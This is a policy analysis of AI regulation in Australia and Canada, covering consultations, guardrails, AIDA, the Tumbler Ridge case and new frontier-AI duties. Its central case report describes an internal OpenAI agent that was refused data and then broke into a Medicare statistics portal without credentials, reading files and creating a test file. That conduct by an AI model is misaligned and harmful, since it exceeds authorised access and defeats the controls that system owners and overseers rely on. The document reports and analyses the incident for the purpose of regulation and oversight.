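Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. The Canadian figures show some of this effect. Of the 3,146 respondents who gave their age, 5% were 65 or older, compared with 23% in Gillespie and colleagues' population-matched sample of Canadians. Of the respondents who named a province, 7.6% were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's people. Over a third of those who named a sector worked in technology.

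Income probably matters too. In the 47-country study, 69% of people who described their income as high thought existing AI regulation was sufficient, compared with 28% of those on low incomes. A consultation that well-off professionals find easier to answer may therefore understate the demand for new rules. But it may also overstate that demand, because people who are alarmed about AI have more reason to answer 26 questions. Nobody can correct for this without knowing who did not respond, so the consultations are a better guide to what organised groups wanted than to how many people agreed with them.

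### Public demand, business demand or neither

Dropping binding rules did not follow public demand in either country. Australia's decision followed business demand more closely, since the Tech Council and the banks had opposed an AI act. But ministers went further than those companies had publicly asked in 2024, when the dispute was mostly about which law should contain the guardrails. The Greens senator David Shoebridge blamed lobbying by technology companies, Startup Daily reported. The outcome is consistent with that, but also with the Productivity Commission's advice, and the same government refused the industry the copyright exception it wanted. In Canada, AIDA lapsed because the prime minister resigned, not because of public or business demand. Industry disliked parts of the bill, and the public had barely heard of it. The government's later choice not to replace AIDA went against what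 most respondents seem to have asked for on safety, and matched the view of one half of a divided group of experts.

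## Case reports: incidents that tested both countries' arrangements

In 2026 Canada had to respond to a mass shooting by a former ChatGPT user, and Australia to a break-in by an AI agent. Australia had not changed its policy before the break-in. As late as April, the Australian Government's response to the *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated that existing laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI's risks.

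### How the agent got into the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian eastern time, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending when it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Some reports date the breach to 18 June, probably because they use American time.

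The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or login credentials, deleted any data, or kept a way back in.

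The Australian government also said the agent had not reached individual medical claims, bank details or patients' histories, according to Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. Albanese said there was no evidence of harm. Outsiders can't fully check this, because OpenAI based its assurance on its own review and the government has kept its full report secret.

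A month after the breach became public, the direct damage still looked small, but the ease of the break-in was worrying. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "not super-sophisticated". The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* had already warned government agencies about this kind of weakness. It said that frontier AI increases the danger from known flaws and ageing systems, and called the result a "vulnerability storm".

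### Ninety-two days

The prime minister's office learned of the breach about three months after it happened. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay.

| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and, once staff had read its email, Services Australia |

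OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. Kwon later said the company wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone affected. In early September Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, travelled to California to meet Altman and other technology executives about working together. By then OpenAI's security staff had known about the breach for weeks, but it is unclear whether Altman knew.

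At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed a report of a security flaw to an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody noticed the message until a daily check of the inbox almost 36 hours later. Staff started to test the claim after the weekend, on Monday 14 September, and confirmed the flaw the next day. Information Age reports that the news took nine days from the email to reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security officials and the Australian institute.

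Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI published an apology to Australians, and on 6 October Kwon apologised in person to a parliamentary committee on AI. He said the staff who sent the email had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. OpenAI has since promised to report such incidents immediately and to intervene at once if it finds agents capable of unauthorised actions.

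### Who had to report the breach?

No Australian rule clearly required OpenAI to report what its agent had done. *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, mentions new laws that require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. It adds that future rules might require something similar of AI companies whose products break into other systems.

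Reporting laws usually put the duty on the organisation that suffers the intrusion, which makes sense when the intruder is a criminal who won't report it. In this case the intruder's owner, OpenAI, knew about the breach a month before Services Australia did. Services Australia could not report a breach it had not noticed, and Kwon agreed that it might never have found this one without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

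Privacy law did not fill the gap, because its duty to notify people of data breaches concerns personal information, and on OpenAI's account the model reached none. White quotes the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, as concerned that AI companies asking for regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already", especially on cyber security. That may well be true of their duty to protect the data they hold, which is different from a duty to tell other organisations about breaking into their systems.

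If OpenAI had been under a 72-hour reporting rule, with the time running from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI did not yet know there was anything to report. Only closer monitoring of its agents could have done that. The rule also would not have stopped an email from sitting unread, so a reporting law needs someone in government whose job is to receive the reports.

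### What the Australian institute knew

The Australian institute had been operating for 17 days when the agent broke in. As a new body, it could hardly have prevented the breach, and it had no power to inspect a model that OpenAI was using internally. The government had made the institute its main source of expertise on AI risk, but the institute learned of the first serious incident through another agency's inbox for public tip-offs, no sooner than the prime minister's office did.

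The institute had a larger role afterwards. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for the rapid review, published on 24 September, listed the institute as one of four bodies that would work with the department. The review covered reporting duties, information sharing and whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Pearlman that Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models". She wanted tests to examine the methods agents use as well as whether they complete their tasks. The international network of institutes had already done this in July 2025, when its testers recorded every step an agent took. Australian researchers therefore had some experience with a suitable method, but no right to apply it to OpenAI's internal models.

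### Whether anyone could be prosecuted

Albanese said the inquiry into the breach would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that several experts wanted a prosecution. Walsh, the University of New South Wales scientist, told Reuters that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking", although his university has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI.

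Intent is the difficulty in applying Australia's Criminal Code, which forbids unauthorised access to restricted data only if the offender intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?* (Patrick, 2026) raises the problem that software cannot be the offender because it has no legal personality. A company can commit the offence, but usually through the conduct of its employees, officers or agents. "Agent" here means someone with authority to act for the company, and an AI agent probably does not qualify.

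Nothing made public suggests that anyone at OpenAI told the model to break in. Albanese said the breach was not malicious, and described an agent that was "told no" and found a way around the barriers. The title of the Lowy Institute's commentary on the breach, *Hostile acts without intent*, sums up the prosecutor's problem fairly well. A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to give internet access to a model without the usual safeguards, but recklessness is not enough for an offence that requires intent.

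By 10 November the government had announced no charges. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when asked that day whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The rapid review suggested a new offence to deal with this.

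One argument for caution about prosecution is that Australia found out only because OpenAI confessed, and a company that expected charges might have stayed silent. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by punishing concealment more severely than the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

### Would the guardrails have made a difference?

Any answer is inference, since Australia never drafted a guardrails bill. The guardrails would probably not have prevented the Medicare breach.

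The proposal focused on systems that companies released or put to use. OpenAI had not released this model, so it could have argued that an internal research run was outside the rules. If the guardrails did apply, guardrail 5, on human oversight, would have been the most relevant, followed by the testing duty in guardrail 4. None of the ten guardrails required anyone to tell the government when a model had broken into someone's system.

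AIDA would have worked no better if the portal had been in Ottawa. Its amendments excluded research and development, so the operator of an internal model might have had no duties under the act. The act's reporting duty also applied only to serious harm.

This case is good evidence of a gap in Australian law, but the guardrails had much the same gap, so critics of the 2025 decision should be careful with it. The most plausible benefit of passing the guardrails would have been indirect. An AI regulator would have given OpenAI an obvious place to send its warning, and officials there might have passed it to ministers within hours.

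### How often does this happen?

One breach can show that the law has a gap, but not how often companies' conduct falls within it, which matters when a government decides how much a remedy should cost.

By 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed non-public data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. One incident involved a research database at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. The company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents in which agents did things their users did not intend. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for further cases.

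A hundred organisations is few compared with billions of runs, so this kind of incident seems very rare in any one run. But a company that runs agents on that scale will still produce many such incidents. The count also depends on how well OpenAI searches its own records. Anthropic told the same committee that it had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. Nobody outside either company can say whether the difference comes from the models, how the companies use them, or how they searched.

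### Tumbler Ridge: what OpenAI knew

In the Canadian case, too, OpenAI alone decided what to do with information that a government would have wanted. On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its abuse-detection systems flagged the account for violent content.

OpenAI said after the shooting that it had considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. It had decided against this because the account did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company contacted the police after the attack.

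The Tumbler Ridge attack was very different from the Medicare breach in June, in which an agent did something nobody had asked it to do. A person carried out the attack, and OpenAI's detection system had worked in the narrow sense that it found the account. The failure, if it was one, was in the human judgement that followed.

Canadian law left that judgement to the company. The federal privacy act for businesses allows, but does not require, an organisation to give personal information to the authorities without consent in some circumstances, such as an emergency that threatens someone's life. Internet services in Canada must report child sexual abuse images, but no equivalent duty applied when a chatbot user wrote about violence.

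### What changed after the shooting

OpenAI made the first change, revising its criteria for contacting the police. It told the Canadian government that it would have referred the account under the new criteria. This admission is significant because it means the choice of threshold affected whether the police were told. It does not show that they would have prevented the attack. They would have received a report about violent conversations months before the shooting, and would have had to decide how to respond.

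The Canadian government relied on meetings and public pressure, and at the end of April its institute was still negotiating access to OpenAI's safety protocols. The privacy commissioners' findings from a separate investigation of ChatGPT concerned the use of personal data and did not settle when a company should call the police.

The main legislative response so far is Bill C-34, which Parliament has not passed. Its emergency measures are for users in crisis, which describes a person at risk of suicide better than one planning to hurt others. The bill's effect on a case like this one would therefore depend on its detailed wording and on what the new regulator expected a safety plan to include.

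A stricter reporting rule would also have drawbacks. If a company referred one user in 10,000 to the police, it would produce 100 reports for every million users. Nearly all of them would concern people who were never going to attack anyone, including novelists, angry teenagers and people who had gone to a chatbot because they did not want to talk to the authorities. Police would have to find the dangerous person among them. A threshold of imminent harm keeps the number of reports down, but it misses someone whose plans are still vague.

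The Tumbler Ridge case shows that the old threshold could miss a future killer. Judging whether it was too high overall would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned and what became of their owners. OpenAI could supply the number of accounts, but what happened to the owners would be much harder to establish.

### Would AIDA have made a difference?

AIDA's duties would have begun almost a year after the shooting at the earliest. What follows is therefore inference about how the act would have applied if it had already been in force.

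Planning violence is a foreseeable use of ChatGPT, so OpenAI would have had to reduce that risk before release. But this duty applied to the system's behaviour, and OpenAI could have pointed out that its safeguards had found the account and removed the user.

The operator's duty to investigate and report suspected serious harm is more relevant. A lawyer for the victims might have argued that the flagged conversations triggered it. The company would have replied that the duty covered harm from the system, not threats by a user. Even if the lawyer had won, the report would have gone to the AI and Data Commissioner, a business regulator, rather than to the police, so AIDA would probably not have prevented the shooting.

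It would have made more difference to the investigation. The commissioner could have demanded OpenAI's internal rules, whereas the Canadian institute had to ask for comparable documents and wait. Ministers would have known sooner whether OpenAI followed its own policy when it decided not to call the police, which is useful to anyone drafting a law on the subject.

### A regulator that could already act

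In both cases, no AI regulator supervised the developer. General law looks stronger where a regulator already supervises the company that uses the AI.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which oversees the soundness of banks, insurers and retirement funds, reviewed their use of AI in late 2025. It described several weaknesses in a public letter in 2026, after Anthropic had announced Mythos. The insurance news site Claims Journal reported that some firms were struggling to keep their information security up to date with threats from AI, and that some depended on a single supplier for many uses. Others relied on AI vendors' presentations and summaries without looking closely at risks such as unpredictable behaviour.

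APRA told firms to have a credible fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation, to test AI-generated code thoroughly for security flaws, and to be ready to act quickly when a tool does not work as expected. It said it would "pursue enforcement" where appropriate against firms that failed to manage the risks in proportion to their size and complexity.

Even without an AI act, APRA's binding standards require the firms it supervises to manage operational risk and protect their information, whatever technology they use. These firms must also notify APRA within 72 hours of becoming aware of a material security incident. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a bank and done serious damage, the bank would have had a clear duty to report it once it noticed, but OpenAI would still have had no duty to do so.

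APRA's review is one of the better pieces of evidence for the Australian government's claim that sector regulators can handle AI. APRA looked for problems before a disaster, covered a whole industry and told firms what it expected. A review of many firms is also a better guide to how common a weakness is than a single incident, although the press account of APRA's letter does not say how many firms had each weakness. The evidence would be stronger if APRA followed its warning by penalising a firm, or if a second review found that the weaknesses had gone.

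The guardrails might have helped more here than in the Medicare case, though this too is inference. Guardrail 8 would have made developers share information about their models with the businesses that use them. A bank that now depends on a sales presentation could have asked for test results and known limits, and the supplier would have been legally required to provide at least some of that information. In 2024 the four largest banks opposed a standalone AI act, but they had something to gain from a rule that bound their suppliers.

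The guardrails would have done less about criminals who use AI to attack a bank, since criminals do not follow rules on testing and record-keeping. APRA's pressure on the banks to improve their defences is probably more useful against them. APRA can require a bank to prepare for an attack by a model like Mythos, but it has no comparable authority over how Anthropic trains or tests that model.

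## What Australia did next: mandatory standards and a planned regulator

On 15 July 2026, in a speech at the University of Sydney, Albanese promised Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". The National AI Plan, released seven months earlier, had relied on existing laws and voluntary guidance. The law firm Baker McKenzie told clients that the speech signalled "a significant shift" and that purpose-built AI regulation was "back on the horizon".

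### What Albanese promised in July

In the text of Albanese's speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, the three adjectives describe rules for data centres. The government had announced expectations for large data centres in March, and Albanese now wanted to give them legal force in a single framework. Companies would have to underwrite new power supply, pay their full share of grid connection costs, and put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. They would also have to use as little water as possible and pay for any extra water infrastructure. In a media release with the same title, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton added that data centres would have to cut their power use when the grid needed it.

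Albanese's other firm commitment concerned creative work. He said no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI without the artist's control, including control over the price, and that anything less "is theft".

The speech proposed no requirement for developers to test models, assess their dangers or report incidents. The release mentioned AI training and listed "safety" among the requirements that the standards would make easier to verify, but ministers explained neither. They had left themselves room to add more. Albanese said he did not want to legislate for every possible risk, because Australia might miss out on investment. The Productivity Commission had made much the same argument against the guardrails.

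The speech changed how the government handled AI more than it changed safety policy. Albanese conceded that ministers had so far dealt with AI "issue-by-issue, sector by sector", which fairly describes the National AI Plan. He wanted the kind of coordination that earlier governments developed for civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s. That day he set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the design of the standards, working with Ayres and Charlton.

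Albanese also argued that Australia had bargaining power. AI needs land and energy, and Australia has plenty of both, so he thought the country could set terms as long as it did so before companies had built "whatever they want, wherever they want". This partly answers the objection that a country with few customers cannot regulate foreign developers. The argument is strongest for companies that want to build or train in Australia, because a developer that only sells chatbot subscriptions there has less to lose by leaving.

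Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, called the standards and the new office "a good starting point". They wanted much more on deepfakes, propaganda, unsafe health apps and threats to public security.

### Between the speech and the breach

Five days later, six ministers announced five AI safety priorities for consumers. In *AI Consumer safety priorities*, Rowland, Wells and colleagues promised to legislate on only one, a digital duty of care that would make AI companies design for safety and deal with potential harm in advance. They promised to consult on privacy and to "examine options" in consumer law for surveillance pricing and shopping by AI agents. They referred workplace safety to an existing forum of government, employers and unions. The attorney-general would develop a framework covering only automated decisions made by federal agencies.

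Most of these priorities would change general law one field at a time, so they are closer to the National AI Plan than to the speech. None concerned frontier models, which the ministers left to the institute.

Albanese also wanted the states' support, because their powers over planning, energy and water overlap with federal powers. He said he would seek agreement in August at National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets the premiers and chief ministers. Baker McKenzie's review of events up to 20 August mentions no agreement, so it is unclear how far the states have committed themselves.

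On 20 August both houses of parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on AI to consider, among other things, whether existing laws were adequate, and to report by 30 November. For the opposition, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) said in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* that they were pleased the government had backed their initiative. The government and the opposition had agreed to re-examine whether existing laws were adequate, a question the National AI Plan had seemed to settle, before anyone in government knew about the Medicare breach.

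### Did the Medicare breach cause the change?

The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. By then Albanese had promised mandatory standards, set up the Office of AI and agreed to the committee. The breach could not have prompted those decisions, but it could have prompted the duties for frontier developers, which he announced 52 days after his office learned of it.

Much of the press treated the breach as the reason for the new measures. The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the planned regulator as a response to it, and White described the new duties the same way. The duties support this explanation because they include notifying the government rapidly of incidents, which a minister would ask for after waiting three months to hear about one.

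There are also signs that the government was moving towards frontier rules anyway. In early July Charlton argued for responding to frontier risks "we cannot yet fully evidence", because it might be too late by the time the evidence was undeniable. This is nearly the opposite of the Productivity Commission's advice to look for gaps in the law first, but Charlton was arguing for the institute, not a statute. The September consultation paper that Neely describes is stronger evidence because it proposed duties, including safety conditions for training frontier models. However, it came out in the same month that the government learned of the breach, so it does not prove that officials would have gone as far without the breach.

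The terms of reference for the rapid review, which PM&C published on 24 September, list "the development of Australia's AI Standards" among the work that the review would inform. The standards were already under way.

The July decision probably led to the bill, and the breach probably changed what went into it. Without the breach, Australia would probably still be preparing a law on data centres and copyright, perhaps with safety conditions for companies that train models in Australia. It seems less likely that it would be planning a regulator for every frontier company that operates in the country. This is a guess, and cabinet papers may one day contradict it.

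### The announcement of 10 November

According to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026), AI companies would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
2. identify and reduce major risks linked to their models;
3. inform the government of cyber security incidents;
4. permit independent assessment of their models;
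5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks, covering governance, risk management and transparency;
6. respond to changes in standards and rules as the technology develops.

The standards would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, according to The New Indian Express. The published accounts define neither "frontier" nor "operate". The government could define "frontier" by again using the training computation threshold that the guardrails paper suggested. "Operate" may be harder to define. A Californian company that sells a chatbot to Australians clearly operates there, but a foreign laboratory that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download might argue that it does not.

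The first duty covers development as well as deployment, which closes a gap that both the guardrails and AIDA left open. It therefore applies even to models that are still internal, as the one that broke into the Medicare portal was.

A new AI safety regulator would enforce the duties. Information Age reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach their security and safety obligations, refuse independent checks or fail to notify the government rapidly. The government has not announced any amounts. For a company of OpenAI's size, a maximum penalty set as a share of global revenue, as in AIDA, would matter far more than a fixed sum.

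Officials said that the Australian institute would carry out the independent assessments, and a different body would penalize companies. Developers can currently refuse the institute's tests, but under the fourth duty they could be penalized for refusing. It is unclear whether the institute would see models before their release, or what would happen to a model that did badly. The published accounts mention no power to keep a dangerous model off the market, a power Canada's minister would have had under the amended AIDA.

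The institute is part of the department that promotes the industry, and its budget is a small fraction of the British institute's. Speaking of the people who would do the testing, Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society wants the government to set capability requirements for anyone who tests high-risk models or investigates serious incidents.

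The sixth duty addresses an objection from within the government. When Ayres announced the institute in November 2025, he said that any rules made then would be "out of date in six months or twelve months' time". A law that requires companies to follow standards as they change could avoid that problem. But parliament would vote on a duty without knowing much of its content, which was one of the main complaints about AIDA.

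### Would the new duties have covered the breach?

Reporters asked Albanese nearly this question on 10 November, and he did not answer it directly, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an article on a website that tracks AI incidents.

The duties, as published, would probably have covered the incident. OpenAI operates in Australia, and the duty on security controls applies during development. The regulator would have had to decide whether letting a model without the usual safeguards use the internet breached that duty. The duty to report rapidly would have been easier to enforce, because OpenAI knew of the incident for 29 days before it told Services Australia.

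If the reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, a company that rarely checks its records gets more time. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover this incident. The government could instead set the deadline from when a company should have known, or use the duty on security controls to require closer monitoring.

### What the rapid review recommended

The government also published 18 recommendations from its review of the breach on 10 November, and accepted all of them. It kept the report itself secret, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

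Most of the known recommendations are for officials to consider something. Under the third, the government would consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a time limit, including "misaligned behaviour", where a model acts against its developer's intentions. This is wider than the duty to report cyber security incidents, because a model can misbehave without breaking into a computer system. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date.

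The fourth is for the government to explore ways to encourage early reports, including of near misses, for fear that companies will otherwise stay quiet. One possibility is to protect those who report. Bot Mutiny quotes the proposal's comparison of such protection with the existing "Limited Use" protections, which restrict what Australian agencies may do with information that a hacked organisation gives them.

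Under the eighth, the Attorney-General's Department would work with the federal police and other agencies to consider changes to criminal law. One option is criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of regulation. Another is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct, if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm.

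Because intent is difficult to prove, the offence would require a prosecutor to show only that the model did harm and the company had been careless, not that anyone at the company wanted the model to break in. Australia already has an offence that works this way. Since September 2024, a company has been guilty of a crime if an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

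Lawyers would argue over both halves of the test in AI cases. It is unclear whether reading non-public files counts as harmful conduct if nobody suffers, and there is little agreement yet on what steps are reasonable for an experimental agent. Frameworks that companies publish under the fifth duty might help, since a prosecutor could compare a company's conduct with its promises. The suggested wording also covers only the developer, so a business that bought a well-made model and caused a disaster by giving it far too much access would fall outside the offence.

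The fourth and eighth recommendations are in tension, because a company that expects prosecution has a reason not to report. Parliament could bar prosecutors from using the report as evidence while still letting them prosecute the conduct. Prosecutors would then have to find their own evidence, which might be hard when the best evidence is in the company's records.

Other recommendations, aimed at the government's own weaknesses, include AI training for agency staff, stronger basic cyber defences and fewer government systems that anyone can reach from the internet. Marles said the review made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". That claim is hard to reconcile with this advice, or with the urgent repairs that took several government websites offline in October after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language.

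The institute should also consider what capacity it needs for research and evaluation, and the government should encourage frontier companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia. The agencies in charge of national crisis plans must consider how AI could change the hazards in those plans and report by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes.

### The six duties beside the ten guardrails

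| | Ten guardrails, September 2024 | Six duties, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI; developers of general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia |
| Risks | Harm to rights, health, safety, legal position, groups and society | Major risks from models, with an emphasis on security |
| Models still in development | Tests before release; purely internal models probably outside | Security controls at every stage |
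| Outside checks | Conformity assessment | Evaluation by the Australian institute |
| Incident reports to government | None | Rapid notification |
| People whom AI decisions affect | Notice that AI is involved, and a way to challenge the result | Nothing announced |
| Information for business customers | Details of data, models and systems | Published frameworks only |
| Enforcement | Undecided | New regulator with "significant penalties" |

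For the handful of companies they cover, the new duties are stronger than the guardrails. In 2024 the government could not say who would enforce the guardrails, and none of them would have ensured that ministers were told about a rogue agent. The narrower scope of the new duties also excludes students with small free models, whom the guardrails might have covered.

But the six duties leave out most of what the guardrails were meant to do. The retailer whose software rates women's job applications lower would have no new duties, because it is not a frontier company. If the software ran on a frontier model, the model's developer would have to manage major risks, but a regulator might not count biased hiring among them. The rejected applicant would get no notice and no way to challenge the result.

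Some of the July priorities might help her. Consultation on privacy could lead to stronger rights over automated decisions, and the digital duty of care might reach some AI products, depending on how the government defines the services covered. The framework for automated decision-making would help her only if she had applied to a federal agency. The government's policy on decisions by ordinary businesses is still roughly what it was in December 2025.

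Banks would not get the information about suppliers' models that they would have received under guardrail 8. A published safety framework would describe how a developer manages risk in general, but perhaps not how a model performs at the task the bank bought it for.

### Industry, researchers and the opposition

OpenAI has not opposed the plan. A spokesperson said the company was examining the recommendations and would work with the government on drafting the legislation, So reports. OpenAI had apologised in person a month earlier, which left it little room to say anything else, and it could still contest the reporting deadline while supporting a reporting duty in general. It also has a commercial interest in Australia, as it is involved in building a very large data centre on the edge of Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

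Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier supply chain by attracting the computing power that companies use for training. She named copyright licensing as the first and main barrier to this. If she is right, two parts of the government's plan conflict. Albanese wants companies to train models in Australia, partly because it gives him bargaining power, but he also wants artists to control whether anyone can train on their work. Copyright need not weaken the new duties, however, because they would apply to companies that operate in the country, wherever they train.

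Walsh argued that the penalties would not be enough. "We've tried fining them," he said, and AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". He wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. The suggested "failure to prevent" offence is aimed at companies, so it would not cover those people unless the government added liability for individuals. A fine based on a share of revenue would meet part of his objection.

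The opposition has mostly pushed in the same direction as the government. On 12 October the joint committee sent Albanese early advice, which Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) summarises. The committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to have early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Experts working inside a company could learn of a breach within days, so on this point the committee went further than the government did a month later. Jonno Duniam, the Liberal senator who co-chairs the committee, spoke to reporters mainly about copyright, and said Australian creators needed control over their material and compensation for its use.

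One senator worried about political interference in the letter, and The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted it. If it did, the letter is weaker evidence of the committee's independent view, although the opposition's co-chair publicly stood by its contents.

The committee's final report, in late November, made more than 40 recommendations, including a safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee supported training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do it, and wanted some computing capacity reserved for domestic use. Several technology executives quoted in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and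 skills gaps* called the report a solid start if the government acted on it. Labor lacks a Senate majority, so the opposition's attitude could decide how easily a bill passes.

### When the bill is due

The government appears not to have published a draft bill by early December 2026. Some reports implied that the changes had already happened. In one, So wrote that the government "has established" the regulator, but ten days after the announcement EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) still described it as planned.

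Reports also differ on the date because the government gave two versions on 15 July. In his speech, Albanese said he would aim to bring the legislation to parliament early in 2027. In a release the same day, he and colleagues said they expected the standards to be "legislated early next year", which would normally mean that parliament had passed them. Baker McKenzie and Information Age both followed the speech. In November, according to Bot Mutiny, Reuters reported only that the government planned to introduce the bill next year. Introduction in early 2027 is the safer reading, and the drafters have had more to do since July because of the new duties for frontier companies.

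The bill is also supposed to contain the energy rules for data centres and the copyright protections, so a dispute over either could delay the frontier safety duties. Canada's Bill C-27 had the same weakness.

Albanese's favourite precedent, the ban on social media accounts for children under 16, gives a rough idea of the timing. He announced it in September 2024, parliament passed it that November, and it took effect in December 2025. If parliament passed the AI bill in the first half of 2027 and again gave companies about a year to prepare, the duties would begin in 2028. A federal election is due by then, and the bill would lapse if Albanese called one before parliament passed it.
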